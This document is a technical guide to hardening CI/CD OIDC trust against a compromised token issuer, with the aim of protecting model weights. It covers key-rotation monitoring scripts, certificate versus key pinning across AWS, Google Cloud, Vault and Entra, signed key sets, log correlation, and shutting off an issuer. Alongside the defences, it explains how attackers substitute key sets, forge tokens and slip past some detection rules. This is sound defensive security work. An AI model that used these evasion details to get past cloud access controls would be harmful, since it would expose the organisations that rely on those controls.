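HashiCorp's Terraform Enterprise, the self-hosted version of HCP Terraform, had a bug that appeared only after nine key rotations. The program numbers its signing keys and replaces them every 90 days by default. One part of it sorted the key numbers numerically, but another sorted them as text, which puts 10 before 9. After the ninth rotation, about 810 days after installation, it misidentified its newest key, and every job that relied on the program's OIDC tokens lost access to its cloud. Azure reported that it had found the key but couldn't verify the signature with it, which suggests that tokens named one key but were signed with another.

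HashiCorp fixed the fault in its hosted service and in version v202407-1 of Terraform Enterprise. Among other things, it suggested that customers who couldn't upgrade rotate less often. The fault took nine rotations to appear, which would have been 270 days with a 30-day period. With a 7-day period it would have appeared after 63 days, when fewer customers depended on the system. Frequent rotation gives an issuer practice and exposes such mistakes early. Testing nine rotations before release would have found this one without any waiting.

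The Cyber Safety Review Board, as quoted in The Stack's *Microsoft roasted over "cascade of security failures"*, found that Microsoft rotated its consumer signing keys by hand until the process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. Microsoft then stopped rotating them and left a 2016 key in service, which Storm-0558 used in 2023. The Board recommended rotating keys automatically, for example monthly, and monitoring the rotation system. Even if Microsoft had added a new key, the 2016 key would have kept working until Microsoft withdrew it.

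The GitLab issue *JWT signing keys should be rotated* claims that GitLab.com has never rotated its keys. It links to a copy of the public keys that someone downloaded on 22 October 2022. The person who filed the issue downloaded the keys again later and found them unchanged. The issue asks GitLab to have the application replace its keys frequently while running. It still recorded no fix in May 2026, though GitLab could have replaced the keys without updating it. Anyone can check by comparing the current keys with the 2022 copy.

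GitLab does rotate some other keys. *Rotate JWT signing keys in CDot non-production environments* describes yearly key replacement for its customer portal, with the same change to follow in production. But GitLab's 2024 design record proposes building the AI services' public keys into their software and rotating them only after a leak. This would avoid the cache problems that had caused GitLab's incidents. It would also let a thief use a stolen key indefinitely if nobody noticed the theft, and scheduled rotation is valuable mostly because it limits the damage from such thefts.

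### Recording an issuer's key set

One download of an issuer's JWKS shows only the keys published at that time, so a customer needs a series of downloads to learn how often the issuer replaces them. This script saves one copy of the JWKS and adds its keys to a history file.

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# Usage: record-jwks.sh ISSUER DIRECTORY
set -euo pipefail
now=$(date -u +%Y-%m-%dT%H:%M:%SZ)
mkdir -p "$2"
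uri=$(curl -fsS "$1/.well-known/openid-configuration" | jq -r .jwks_uri)
curl -fsS -D "$2/$now.headers" -o "$2/$now.json" "$uri"
jq -r --arg t "$now" --arg u "$uri" \
  '.keys[] | [$t, $u, .kid, .kty, (.n // .x)] | @tsv' \
  "$2/$now.json" >> "$2/history.tsv"
```

Running the script every hour is enough to date a normal rotation. Running it from two unrelated networks can reveal a key that the issuer serves to only some clients. The history should be stored where build jobs can't change it. The saved headers show how long the issuer lets relying parties cache the key set.

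The next command prints the first and last time that each key appeared, followed by the start of the key itself and its `kid`.

```bash
awk -F'\t' '{ k = substr($5, 1, 16) " " $3 }
  !(k in first) { first[k] = $1 }
  { last[k] = $1 }
  END { for (k in first) print first[k], last[k], k }' history.tsv | sort
```

The JWKS doesn't show which key the issuer is signing with, because it may also include a spare key or an old one kept during a rotation. A scheduled build job can identify the signing key by requesting a token and recording the `kid` from its header. The job should print only that value, since anyone who reads the whole token in a log could use it until it expires.

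```bash
jq -rR 'split(".")[0] | gsub("-";"+") | gsub("_";"/")
  | @base64d | fromjson | .kid' <<< "$TOKEN"
```

Together, the two records show how much warning relying parties get before a new key comes into use and how long the old one remains afterwards.

| Observation | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new key appears, signs a day or more later, and the old key then disappears | Planned rotation | Record the dates |
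| The `kid` changes but the key doesn't | New label on the old key | Don't count it as a rotation |
| New keys appear but an old one never leaves | Incomplete rotation, as at Microsoft | Ask when the issuer will withdraw the old key |
| The signing key disappears and its replacement signs at once | Emergency, or a careless rotation | Ask the issuer, and search cloud logs for unexplained logins |
| A key appears that no token from the test job names | Spare key, key for another purpose, or a key that an attacker added | Ask the issuer what it is for |
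| `jwks_uri` changes | Planned move, or tampering with the discovery document | Confirm through another channel |

Relying parties can also break when an issuer changes the address where it publishes its keys. HashiCorp's *Vault JWT auth failing due to error verifying token signature* reports that GitLab retired the address ending in `/-/jwks`, and Vault servers configured with that address could no longer fetch GitLab's keys. The record should therefore include the address as well as the keys.

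A customer who sees no change for 90 days can conclude that the issuer doesn't rotate every 90 days or less. Confirming a regular schedule takes records of at least two complete rotations, or several months of records if the schedule is quarterly. Older copies can shorten the wait, and the 2022 download gives GitLab.com customers a starting point. Customers of GitHub and CircleCI will probably have to start their own records, although the Internet Archive may have copies of any of these public files.

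Even a perfect public record doesn't show where the issuer keeps the private key or whether it destroys old copies. A customer has to ask the issuer about both, and about when it last practised an emergency replacement. If the issuer won't answer, a cautious customer would plan as though an intruder could copy the key and keep using it for the longest period consistent with the record.

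## Deciding what to pin: server certificates or signing keys

When an administrator registers GitHub's issuer in AWS, the "thumbprint" field identifies a TLS certificate, which protects the connection over which AWS downloads the JWKS. It doesn't restrict the account to GitHub's current signing key, and since 2023 AWS has normally ignored it for GitHub. Google Cloud and Vault let customers pin the signing keys in advance, but AWS and Microsoft Entra don't.

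### What each thumbprint hashes

A web server proves its identity with a chain of certificates. An intermediate certificate authority signs the server's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate's. The thumbprint in an AWS account is the SHA-1 hash of the topmost intermediate certificate. AWS calculates it with two commands, where `HOST` is the hostname from the issuer's `jwks_uri`.

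```bash
openssl s_client -servername HOST -showcerts -connect HOST:443
openssl x509 -in certificate.crt -fingerprint -sha1 -noout
```

The first command prints the chain. The administrator saves the last certificate as `certificate.crt`, and the second command hashes it. Without its colons, the hash is 40 hexadecimal characters long. It covers the whole certificate, including the authority's name, public key and expiry date, but does not depend on the key that signs tokens.

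AWS uses the intermediate's certificate so that customers don't have to change anything when the issuer renews its own certificate. But any certificate from the same authority for the same domain name will also pass the check.

A signing key has a different kind of thumbprint. Jones and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Key (JWK) Thumbprint*, the internet standard RFC 7638, define it as a hash of the public key alone. For an RSA key, the calculation keeps the exponent `e`, the key type `kty` and the modulus `n`, writes them in that order without spaces, and hashes the result, usually with SHA-256. Their worked example, with the middle of the modulus left out here, is:

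```text
{"e":"AQAB","kty":"RSA","n":"0vx7agoebGcQSu...JzKnqDKgw"}

NzbLsXh8uDCcd-6MNwXF4W_7noWXFZAfHkxZsRGC9Xs
```

The key in the example also has a `kid` and an `alg`. Jones and Sakimura leave them out so that a key has the same thumbprint however its owner labels it. This script prints the thumbprint of each RSA key in a saved JWKS:

```bash
jq -c '.keys[] | select(.kty == "RSA") | {e, kty, n}' jwks.json |
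while IFS= read -r key; do
  printf '%s' "$key" | openssl dgst -sha256 -binary |
    openssl base64 -A | tr '/+' '_-' | tr -d '='
  echo
done
```

Some issuers use a key's thumbprint as its `kid`, but comparing `kid` values is no substitute for calculating the thumbprint, because someone who can write to the key set can give their own key any `kid`.

Key thumbprints work better for listing accepted keys than for listing banned ones. Jones and Sakimura point out that the usual exponent, `AQAB`, can also be written as `AAEAAQ`. This encodes the same number but changes the thumbprint, so software that allows both encodings could accept a re-encoded copy of a banned key.

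### The attack that pinning addresses

Pinning defends against a substituted key set, in which an attacker adds their own public key to the list that relying parties download. On the OAuth standards group's mailing list in 2024, Heilman gave the example of an issuer that keeps its JWKS in a database. An attacker who finds an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider run database commands through a website, can add a key to the list. This works even if the issuer's real signing key is in an HSM.

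Even a short attack can have lasting effects. Madden, another participant, described an attacker who obtains a certificate for the issuer's domain by mistake or fraud and briefly answers requests for the key set. The attacker adds a `Cache-Control` header that lets clients keep the set for a very long time, so clients that obey it still trust the attacker's key after the issuer regains control of its address.

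Checking a certificate thumbprint stops an attacker who diverts the connection and presents a certificate from a different authority. It doesn't help if the attacker's certificate comes from the same authority, or if the attacker has changed the list of signing keys on the issuer's real server. Pinning the signing keys stops all three attacks, because the relying party never reads the published list.

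Neither kind of pin stops someone who has stolen the current signing key, because the server's certificate is genuine and the matching public key is on the customer's list of accepted keys.

Key pinning can still help if the thief has a key other than the pinned one. For example, a customer who pins only GitLab's build key is no longer exposed to theft of the login key in the same set. Pinning the current key also protects against theft of an old key that the issuer has stopped using but not withdrawn, like the 2016 key that Storm-0558 stole from Microsoft.

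But pinning can make a theft of the current key worse, because a relying party that has pinned the key keeps accepting it after the issuer withdraws it, until an administrator removes it. An on-call administrator who hears of the theft immediately might remove it within an hour, which is better than the 24-hour cache time assumed for the big clouds. At a company where nobody is watching for such news, the stolen key could work for months.

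### How AWS stopped relying on thumbprints

AWS used to check the thumbprint whenever it fetched an issuer's keys, and a mismatch stopped every job that used the issuer. In January 2022 GitHub renewed its server certificates, and the intermediate authority changed unexpectedly. This change did not involve GitHub's signing keys, but deployments to AWS failed until customers added the new thumbprint, `6938fd4d98bab03faadb97b34396831e3780aea1`, to the identity provider settings in each account.

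Customers who had registered only one thumbprint got errors again in June 2023, because GitHub's servers could return either of two cross-signed intermediate certificates. Cross-signing gives one intermediate authority several certificates with different signatures. These certificates can all contain the same public key, but each has a different thumbprint because the thumbprint is a hash of the whole certificate. GitHub told customers to register both thumbprints.

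AWS then began verifying GitHub's certificate automatically. It emailed customers that the change would take effect on 6 July 2023, according to the blogger kakakakakku (2023), in *GitHub Actions と AWS を OIDC で連携するときに自動的に証明書の検証をしてくれるようになった*. A week later GitHub (2023) confirmed that AWS now relied on trusted root authorities. AWS's CloudFormation templates still required a thumbprint, but kakakakakku found that any 40 valid characters would work, such as forty `a`s.

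Customers of other issuers had to wait for an exemption. An intermediate version of AWS's documentation exempts Auth0, GitHub, GitLab, Google, and any issuer that keeps its JWKS in an Amazon S3 bucket. A GitLab.com user had already warned in *All AWS OIDC integrations will break before 31th Dec 2024* that customers' logins would fail whenever GitLab's certificate authority changed. The user saw a workaround in the S3 exemption, since AWS would ignore the thumbprint if GitLab moved its JWKS to S3. That would have prevented the outages, but it would also have let anyone with write access to the bucket replace the key set.

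AWS (2024) announced in July 2024 that its China regions would trust root certificate authorities for all new and existing issuers, with no action needed from customers. *UpdateOpenIDConnectProviderThumbprint* gives the same rule for AWS's main regions.

AWS still uses the thumbprint in three situations:

- The JWKS server's certificate doesn't come from an authority that AWS trusts. This includes self-signed certificates.
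- AWS can't retrieve the server's certificate.
- The server requires version 1.3 of TLS.

For GitHub, GitLab.com and CircleCI, an administrator can normally leave the thumbprint field alone. An audit rule that requires a correct thumbprint for GitHub adds almost no security, though a correct value is better than a placeholder of forty `a`s in case AWS ever falls back on it. An administrator also can't block GitHub's tokens in an emergency by entering a wrong thumbprint, because AWS will still accept them.

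The thumbprint field matters most to a company that runs its own issuer with a certificate signed by a private certificate authority. AWS stores up to five thumbprints per issuer, so the company can add the new thumbprint before it changes certificates.

### Where customers can pin signing keys

| Relying party | Can the customer pin signing keys? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Yes, up to 8 | Upload a JWKS file |
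| HashiCorp Vault and OpenBao | Yes | List the keys in `jwt_validation_pubkeys` |
| Anthropic's API | Yes | Register the issuer with `inline` keys |
| AWS | No | AWS downloads keys from `jwks_uri` |
| Microsoft Entra | No | Entra downloads keys from the issuer |

Google Cloud offers uploads for issuers whose addresses it can't reach, but an upload can also replace the keys of a public issuer.

```bash
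gcloud iam workload-identity-pools providers update-oidc PROVIDER \
  --location=global --workload-identity-pool=POOL \
  --jwk-json-path=accepted-keys.json
```

Each upload replaces all the earlier keys, and Google can't restore them, so the administrator should keep a copy of every file. Uploading an empty file deletes the pinned keys and makes Google fetch keys from the issuer again. A pinned provider also needs a pool of its own, because a grant to the whole pool would admit identities from any unpinned provider in it.

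Each Vault login method must get its keys from exactly one of a discovery address, a JWKS address or a fixed list of public keys, according to HashiCorp's *JWT/OIDC auth method (API)*. A second login method at another path can use a different source, according to HashiCorp's *JWT/OIDC auth method*. A company can therefore pin keys for the few roles that reach model weights and leave the other roles unchanged.

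```bash
vault auth enable -path=jwt-weights jwt
vault write auth/jwt-weights/config \
  bound_issuer="https://gitlab.com" \
  jwt_validation_pubkeys=@gitlab-build-key.pem
```

The file holds the key in PEM, a text format, so the administrator has to convert it from the JWKS. When Vault uses discovery, its standard OIDC checks include the issuer's name. With fixed keys, the administrator should set `bound_issuer` to the expected name. After recreating the sensitive roles at the new path, the administrator must delete them from the old one, or an attacker with a substituted key set can still use them there.

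Vault administrators can also use `jwks_ca_pem` or `oidc_discovery_ca_pem` to choose which certificate authorities Vault trusts when it connects to the server that publishes the signing keys. If the setting is empty, OpenBao, an open-source fork of Vault, uses the machine's default list, according to its *JWT/OIDC auth method (API)* documentation. Like AWS's thumbprint, these settings protect the connection but don't pin the signing keys.

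Anthropic recommends `inline` keys for isolated networks and for customers who want to control rotation. With inline keys, it makes no request to the issuer. With `explicit_url`, it still fetches the JWKS, but from a fixed address. This protects against an attacker who changes `jwks_uri` in the discovery document, but not against one who changes the key set at that address.

Neither an issuer's record in AWS nor a federated identity credential in Entra has a field for a signing key. Microsoft's *Important considerations and restrictions for federated identity credentials* lists the Entra credential's fields as issuer, subject, audience, name and description. Microsoft downloads up to 100 signing keys from the issuer.

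AWS has even moved its OpenSearch search service away from fixed keys. Customers used to enter public keys by hand and update them at every rotation. Since April 2026, the service can fetch the keys from a URL, according to *Amazon OpenSearch Service now supports JWKS URL configuration for JWT authentication* (2026). This saves work, but it makes customers who switch vulnerable if someone substitutes the key set.

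An AWS customer can still pin signing keys indirectly. The build job logs in to a Vault server that has those keys fixed, and Vault creates the AWS credentials. The AWS role that reads the weights must then stop trusting GitHub directly. But anyone who breaks into the Vault server can reach the weights.

Only two of the six paths in `example-lab`'s inventory allow key pinning: the Google Cloud pool that trusts CircleCI and the Vault role that trusts GitLab.com. The Vault role is the better candidate. GitLab.com reportedly hasn't rotated its keys in years, so a pinned key would have needed little upkeep so far. Pinning only the build key would also make Vault reject tokens signed with the login key. The `kid` in a build job's token identifies the key to pin.

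### When the issuer rotates without notice

If an issuer starts signing with a new key as soon as it publishes the key, a relying party with pinned keys rejects every new token until someone updates the list. The cause may not be obvious from the job's log. Anthropic's API, for example, returns "Authentication failed" whatever went wrong and records the reason only in the customer's authentication history.

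Let *W* be the time between the new key's publication and its first use, and *D* the time the customer takes to notice, confirm and install it. Jobs fail for *D* − *W*, or not at all if *W* is longer than *D*.

A company might check the JWKS every hour, need two hours to confirm a key and half an hour to install it, and have staff at work from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. If the key appears at 10:00 on a Tuesday, *D* is at most 3.5 hours. If it appears at 17:00 on a Friday, nobody looks at it until Monday morning and *D* is 66.5 hours.

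| Notice before first use | Outage, key published on Tuesday | Outage, key published on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 hours | 66.5 hours |
| 15 minutes | 3.25 hours | 66.25 hours |
| 24 hours | None | 42.5 hours |
| 72 hours | None | None |

Anthropic advises publishing keys 15 minutes early, which is enough time for software that refreshes automatically but not for a company that updates keys by hand. Such a company needs about three days' notice, or four if Monday is a holiday. An issuer that gave that much warning in the past may not do so again, and in an emergency it will give none.

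If operators respond to an outage by copying whatever key the issuer now publishes, they could pin a substituted key. It is safer to first have a build job request a token and check its signature with the new key. A valid signature shows that the issuer signs with that key. A key that an outsider slipped into the JWKS would fail this test unless the outsider also controlled the signing system.

This test works only after the issuer has started using the key. Before then, the customer can compare copies of the JWKS fetched over several networks and ask the issuer about the key.

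A script that runs hourly can do most of this work. It adds a key to the pinned list once the key has been public for, say, 48 hours, and removes a key within an hour of the issuer withdrawing it. The relying party then never trusts a substituted key that the issuer notices and withdraws within those 48 hours. The company still needs a person who can approve a key early if the issuer gives less than 48 hours' notice.

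Two mistakes would undo the protection. If the attacker empties the JWKS and the script then uploads an empty file to Google Cloud, Google goes back to fetching keys from the compromised issuer. The script should alert someone instead of uploading an empty list. It also must not run as a build job that logs in with the issuer's tokens, since anyone who could forge those tokens could then change the list.

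### Signed key sets

Pinning would need less upkeep if the issuer signed its list of keys. The relying party could then accept new keys automatically, provided that the list had a valid signature from a key the web server didn't hold.

The most developed proposal of this kind for ordinary OIDC issuers is an internet draft by Barnes of Cisco and Goldberg of BastionZero. Barnes and Goldberg (2024), in *Proof of Issuer Key Authority (PIKA)*, put the issuer's public keys inside a signed token of their own, together with a certificate for the issuer's domain. To check it, a relying party:

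1. confirms that the issuer's name is the one it looked up and that the proof hasn't expired;
2. checks that the certificate comes from a trusted authority and matches the issuer's domain;
3. verifies the proof's signature with the certificate's key;
4. confirms that the build token dates from the period in which its signing key was valid.

Barnes and Goldberg designed the format mainly for checking tokens when the issuer is offline. One of their examples is a video conference with 1,000 participants and 10 issuers, where participants would otherwise download keys about 10,000 times in total as they joined. Another is proving years later who signed a piece of software.

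Heilman said that signed proofs would also stop the SQL injection attack if relying parties refused unsigned lists, because an attacker who added a key to the issuer's database couldn't sign a new proof. Madden objected that an attacker with a fraudulent certificate could sign a false proof with a distant expiry date. Heilman agreed that the draft wouldn't stop this.

The draft's security section describes a bigger problem, which is that the key that signs the proof has the same sort of certificate as the web server and may be on that server, so an intruder there could take it and sign a false list. Barnes and Goldberg suggest certificates reserved for this purpose, or a separate domain name such as `_pika.example.com`. If a key on the list is stolen, it remains acceptable until every proof that lists it as valid has expired. Shorter-lived proofs reduce that time but require more signing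 and more downloads.

Other members of the working group disliked the use of web certificates. In *Call for adoption*, DW argued that authorities issue them to secure network traffic, and that signing other messages with them would break many organisations' security rules. Barnes replied that whoever controls an issuer's domain can already impersonate it, and that the draft doesn't change this. That is a fair answer for the uses he had in mind, but it means the draft by itself gives a customer worried about substituted keys little extra protection against an attacker who has taken over the domain.

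The group declined to adopt the draft in June 2024. It considered the draft again in September, although Dzhuvinov noted that only the section on stolen keys had changed. Barnes and Goldberg's draft expired in January 2025 without the group's backing.

A related standard, the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Federation 1.0*, is further along. It lets an issuer publish a `signed_jwks_uri`, the address of a signed key set. The issuer signs the set with a key from a separate statement about itself, as a contributor explains in *[Federation][Metadata] Redefinition of signed_jwks_uri*. Relying parties learn through a third party whether to trust the issuer. Hedberg, Jones and colleagues (2026) published a final version of the standard, *OpenID Federation 1.1*, in May. But the instructions for connecting an outside issuer to AWS, Google Cloud, Entra or Vault include no option to require a signed key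 set, so customers can't yet use one to protect their build roles.

### Comparing the methods

For now, an AI developer should leave AWS's thumbprints unchanged for the public issuers. It should pin signing keys only on the few paths that reach model weights, and only if someone can update the list of pinned keys at short notice. None of the methods below stops a thief who has the current signing key or corrects a false claim in a token.

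| Method | What it stops | What breaks it | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted root authorities (AWS's usual check) | A diverted connection, unless the attacker has a certificate for the domain | The server's certificate expires | The issuer and the relying party |
| Certificate thumbprint, or chosen authorities in Vault | A diverted connection with a certificate from another authority | The issuer changes its certificate authority | The customer |
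| Fixed JWKS address | A changed `jwks_uri` | The issuer moves its key set | The customer |
| Pinned signing keys | Any substituted key set, and theft of a published key that the customer left out | The issuer signs with a new key | The customer, who must also remove withdrawn keys |
| Pinned keys with a 48-hour wait for new ones | A substituted key set that the issuer corrects within 48 hours | The issuer uses a new key less than 48 hours after publishing it | The customer's script, with a person on call |
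| Signed key set (not yet available for build roles) | A changed list, unless the attacker can also sign it | The signature or its certificate expires | The issuer |

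## Limiting the damage and responding to an issuer compromise

Pinning keys, matching exact subjects and checking numeric IDs all fail against a thief who has the issuer's current signing key. A company can still rely on controls that don't depend on the token, such as restricting which networks requests can come from, limiting which identities can decrypt a file, or requiring an engineer to approve a release. It has to set these up in advance because it may not learn of a theft for weeks.

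### Keeping build jobs away from the weights

The most reliable control is to give build roles no access to the weights at all. Taking the permission away from each role is a start, but someone can add it back later, so the bucket should refuse build jobs as well. When a role session begins with an OIDC token, AWS records the issuer in the session under the condition key `aws:FederatedProvider`. A bucket policy can test that key:

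```json
{
  "Sid": "NoWeightsForBuildJobs",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:s3:::example-lab-weights",
    "arn:aws:s3:::example-lab-weights/*"
  ],
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": {
      "aws:FederatedProvider":
        "arn:aws:iam::*:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com*"
    }
  }
}
```

AWS fills in this value from its own record of the issuer. A thief can't change it, because the stolen key wouldn't validate a token that names a different issuer. The rule denies every S3 action, not only reading, because a thief who could edit the bucket's policy could delete the rule. The final asterisk extends the rule to GitHub's separate issuer addresses for enterprises.

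A session could probably get past the bucket's rule by using its credentials to assume a second role, which AWS calls role chaining. AWS documents the key only for sessions that began with an OIDC token, so the second session probably lacks it. Build roles therefore also need a rule that stops them from assuming any role that can read the weights.

Releases still have to reach the weights somehow. `example-lab` could move that work to a small release service that runs under an identity no build job can assume:

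1. The build job uploads the new serving software and asks the release service to deploy it with a particular model.
2. An engineer opens the request on a page that the company hosts, checks the hash of the software against the reviewed build, and approves it with a hardware security key.
3. The release service checks the approval, decrypts the weights and deploys them.

If an engineer must approve each request, a thief with a forged token can still send one but needs that approval for it to go through. GitHub's own approval step wouldn't help, because the thief never starts a job. If the company builds on GitLab.com, the approval page shouldn't use "sign in with GitLab", because one JWKS holds the keys for both logins and build jobs.

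The release service should accept only a few fixed operations. If a request could include a script to run next to the weights, a hurried approval would give a thief full access to them. The service must also be deployed separately from the company's build jobs, or a thief could replace the service with a version that skips the approval.

Encryption adds a second barrier in case someone misconfigures the bucket. If AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) holds the key that encrypts the weights, reading a file requires permission both to read the bucket and to decrypt with that key. Only the release service should have permission to decrypt. KMS also has grants, which let a key's user pass on that permission without editing a policy. One of AWS's *resource control policy examples* blocks grants unless an AWS service needs them.

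### Network conditions

Some jobs can't do without the weights, such as a test that loads the model. For those, the company can run the jobs on its own machines and require requests to come from its own network. In AWS that network is a virtual private cloud (VPC), and its machines can reach AWS through a private entrance called a VPC endpoint. AWS's *Use VPC condition keys to control federated access* gives a condition for the role's trust policy:

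```json
"StringEquals": {
  "aws:SourceVpcArn": "arn:aws:ec2:us-west-2:111122223333:vpc/vpc-111bbb22"
}
```

A request over the public internet has no `aws:SourceVpcArn`, so it fails the condition. The older key `aws:SourceVpc` contains only the VPC's ID, which is unique only within a region. Rules that test the public address, `aws:SourceIp`, don't work for requests through a VPC endpoint, because AWS leaves that value empty.

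The same condition belongs on the bucket, so that nobody can copy credentials from a genuine job and use them outside the network.

AWS's sample for applying the condition to a whole organisation doesn't stop a thief on the public internet. It denies a request only if the request came through a VPC endpoint and the VPC is the wrong one, and the thief uses no endpoint. AWS says that removing the endpoint test, named `Null`, closes the gap. But that also blocks every job on GitHub's machines and, because the sample covers SAML as well, staff who log in from the internet. A company can avoid most of that disruption by taking SAML out of the rule and attaching it only to the accounts that hold weights.

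Elastic's *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure* recommends limiting build roles to the address ranges of GitHub's runners. This takes little effort, but a thief can get around it by running a GitHub job.

### Limiting which issuers the organisation accepts

A large company can't rely on every team to write good trust policies, so AWS offers two kinds of rule that apply across many accounts. A service control policy limits what the company's own identities can do, and a resource control policy limits what anyone can do to the company's resources, as AWS explains. Someone who presents a token isn't yet one of the company's identities, so a rule about which issuers to accept has to be a resource control policy.

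This one accepts GitHub and a single Kubernetes cluster:

```json
{
  "Sid": "AcceptOnlyListedIssuers",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotLike": {
      "aws:FederatedProvider": [
        "arn:aws:iam::*:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
        "arn:aws:iam::*:oidc-provider/oidc.eks.us-east-1.amazonaws.com/id/CLUSTER"
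      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The list should give each cluster's full address. Any AWS customer can create a cluster whose address begins with `oidc.eks`, so a wildcard would also accept other customers' clusters.

A second rule can accept only the company's own jobs. Wiz's *How to use AWS Resource Control Policies* does this by requiring GitHub subjects to match `repo:octo-org/*`, and AWS's examples use the same pattern. GitHub's newer `@` subjects don't match that pattern, so the rule would block the company's own new repositories. `example-lab` would need to list both `repo:example-lab/*` and `repo:example-lab@65/*`. For its example, AWS also tells customers to fill in their "enterprise slug", but GitHub's default subject contains the organisation's name, which may differ.

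Together, the two rules stop some failures and not others.

| Failure | Do the rules stop it? |
|---|---|
| A team connects an unapproved build service to AWS | Yes |
| A thief steals the key of an issuer that isn't on the list | Yes |
| A role has no subject condition, and a stranger's genuine GitHub job tries to assume it | Yes |
| A stranger reclaims an old organisation name that a role still trusts | Yes, if the rules don't list that name |
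| An issuer on the list gives a fork the project's identity | No |
| Malicious code runs in one of the company's own jobs | No |
| A thief steals GitHub's key or substitutes its key set | No |
| Any of these affects a role in the organisation's management account | No |

The last row is there because AWS resource control policies cover only an organisation's member accounts. The management account, which controls the others, should therefore have no build roles.

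These rules are most useful against key theft when they reduce the number of issuers a company trusts. A company that goes from three issuers to one is no longer exposed to theft of the other two issuers' keys. Google Cloud has a comparable setting, `iam.workloadIdentityPoolProviders`, that limits which issuers administrators can add but doesn't remove those they added earlier.

### Matching cloud logins to build jobs

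When a genuine job logs in to AWS, both AWS and GitHub record it. If a thief logs in with a token they signed on their own computer, only AWS has a record. Comparing the two sets of records can therefore reveal forged tokens even though they look valid.

AWS's log, CloudTrail, contains an `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity` entry for each successful exchange. According to AWS, the entry includes the time, the role, the subject, the audience, the issuer, the caller's address and a session name that the caller chose. It also includes the ID of the access key that AWS handed out, which investigators can use to follow the session's later actions. This command extracts the useful fields from a log file:

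```bash
jq -r '.Records[]
  | select(.eventName == "AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity" and .errorCode == null)
  | [.eventTime, .responseElements.subjectFromWebIdentityToken,
     .requestParameters.roleSessionName, .sourceIPAddress,
     .responseElements.credentials.accessKeyId] | @tsv' cloudtrail.json
```

The simplest comparison is to check whether a job with that subject was running at that time. This works well for a role that few jobs use. If a role's jobs run for a total of 20 minutes a day, a forged login at a random time has a 1.4% chance of coinciding with one. For a busy role with 200 ten-minute jobs a day, starting at random times, the chance is about 75%, so the comparison would miss most forgeries.

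An exact match needs an identifier for the job. GitHub's tokens contain `run_id`, which identifies a run of a workflow, and `run_attempt`, which counts the retries. A run can contain many jobs, and no claim identified an individual job until GitHub added `check_run_id` in November 2025.

CloudTrail doesn't record any of these three claims. trackr.live's *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo* notes that the entry has only the subject, issuer and audience from the token. The job can get `check_run_id` into the log by reading it from its token and including it in the session name, for example `ci-399444496`. The trust policy can use the condition key `sts:RoleSessionName` to require a name that begins with `ci-`.

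The comparison then has four steps:

1. Take the check run ID from the session name in CloudTrail.
2. Ask GitHub for that job: `gh api repos/OWNER/REPO/check-runs/ID`.
3. Raise an alert if the job doesn't exist, wasn't running at the time, or has no reason to use the role.
4. Raise an alert if more logins carry the same ID than the job normally makes.

The last step matters because the thief also chooses the session name. AWS can't check the name against the token, because AWS trust policies can't test GitHub's `run_id` or `check_run_id` claims. A thief who can see the company's jobs could copy a real job's ID, but the real job's login would then create a duplicate session name.

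An administrator can configure Vault to copy chosen claims from each token into its audit log, including `check_run_id` and `jti`, the token's unique identifier. The thief can still forge these claims, but has to invent a `jti` that GitHub never issued. Customers could check for this only if GitHub gave them a list of the tokens it had issued.

CloudTrail logs can have gaps. Logins through a regional AWS address appear in that region's log, so a company that collects logs from only one region would miss a thief who logged in through another. CloudTrail also doesn't record who read which file in a bucket unless the company turns on data events. Without them, the company may learn that a thief had access to the weights but not whether the thief copied them.

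Alerts on unusual networks may miss forged tokens. Elastic's alert fires when someone uses the same credentials both from GitHub's runners and from elsewhere, which suggests they were stolen from a real job. An attacker who forges a token may never use a runner, so the alert would not fire.

### If the issuer's records are false

An intruder who can reach GitHub's signing key may also be able to change GitHub's job records. Adding a false job would hide a forged login. Deleting a record wouldn't help the intruder, because it would make a genuine login look forged.

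A company can copy GitHub's job records as they appear, which lets it catch false records that the intruder adds later. If a job dated Monday first appears on Thursday, someone may have invented it. This check would miss a false record that appears at the same time as the forged login.

Jobs on the company's own runners are easier to verify because those machines keep a log that GitHub doesn't control. Every login to a sensitive role should match a job in both the runner's log and GitHub's. This is another reason to run jobs that use sensitive roles on the company's own machines, provided the runner sends its log somewhere the jobs can't edit it.

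### Shutting off the issuer

The first step in the response is to refuse new tokens. Revoking sessions before that would achieve little, because a thief with the signing key could immediately log in again. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* confirms that revocation doesn't affect anyone who assumes the role afterwards.

| Relying party | Refuse new tokens | End access already granted |
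|---|---|---|
| AWS | Remove the issuer from the organisation's list; delete its record in the management account | Deny all live sessions that began with the issuer |
| Google Cloud | Disable the workload identity pool | The same step blocks the pool's existing tokens; also disable any service accounts that jobs impersonated |
| Microsoft Entra | Delete the federated identity credentials | Remove the Azure role assignments |
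| Vault | Disable the login method, after saving its settings | The same step revokes its Vault tokens, but not every cloud credential that Vault handed out |
| PyPI and npm | Remove the trusted publisher | Check for unexpected releases |

On Google Cloud, tokens that Google has already issued keep working if you disable only the provider. Disabling the whole pool blocks them, but they work again if someone re-enables the pool before they expire.

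On AWS, a service control policy can end the live sessions in all member accounts:

```json
{
  "Sid": "StopSessionsFromGitHub",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": {
      "aws:FederatedProvider":
        "arn:aws:iam::*:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com*"
    }
  }
}
```

AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* notes that policy changes can take a few minutes to apply. It also explains that an explicit denial is safer than removing a role's permissions, because a denial overrides a bucket's own policy, which may otherwise still grant the role access.

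The policy above doesn't cover the management account. It probably misses sessions that the thief reached through role chaining, and it misses AWS credentials that came through Vault, because those sessions didn't begin with the build service's token. For chained and Vault sessions, AWS provides a policy that uses `aws:TokenIssueTime` to block credentials for listed roles if they were issued before a chosen time. The inventory should show which roles to list.

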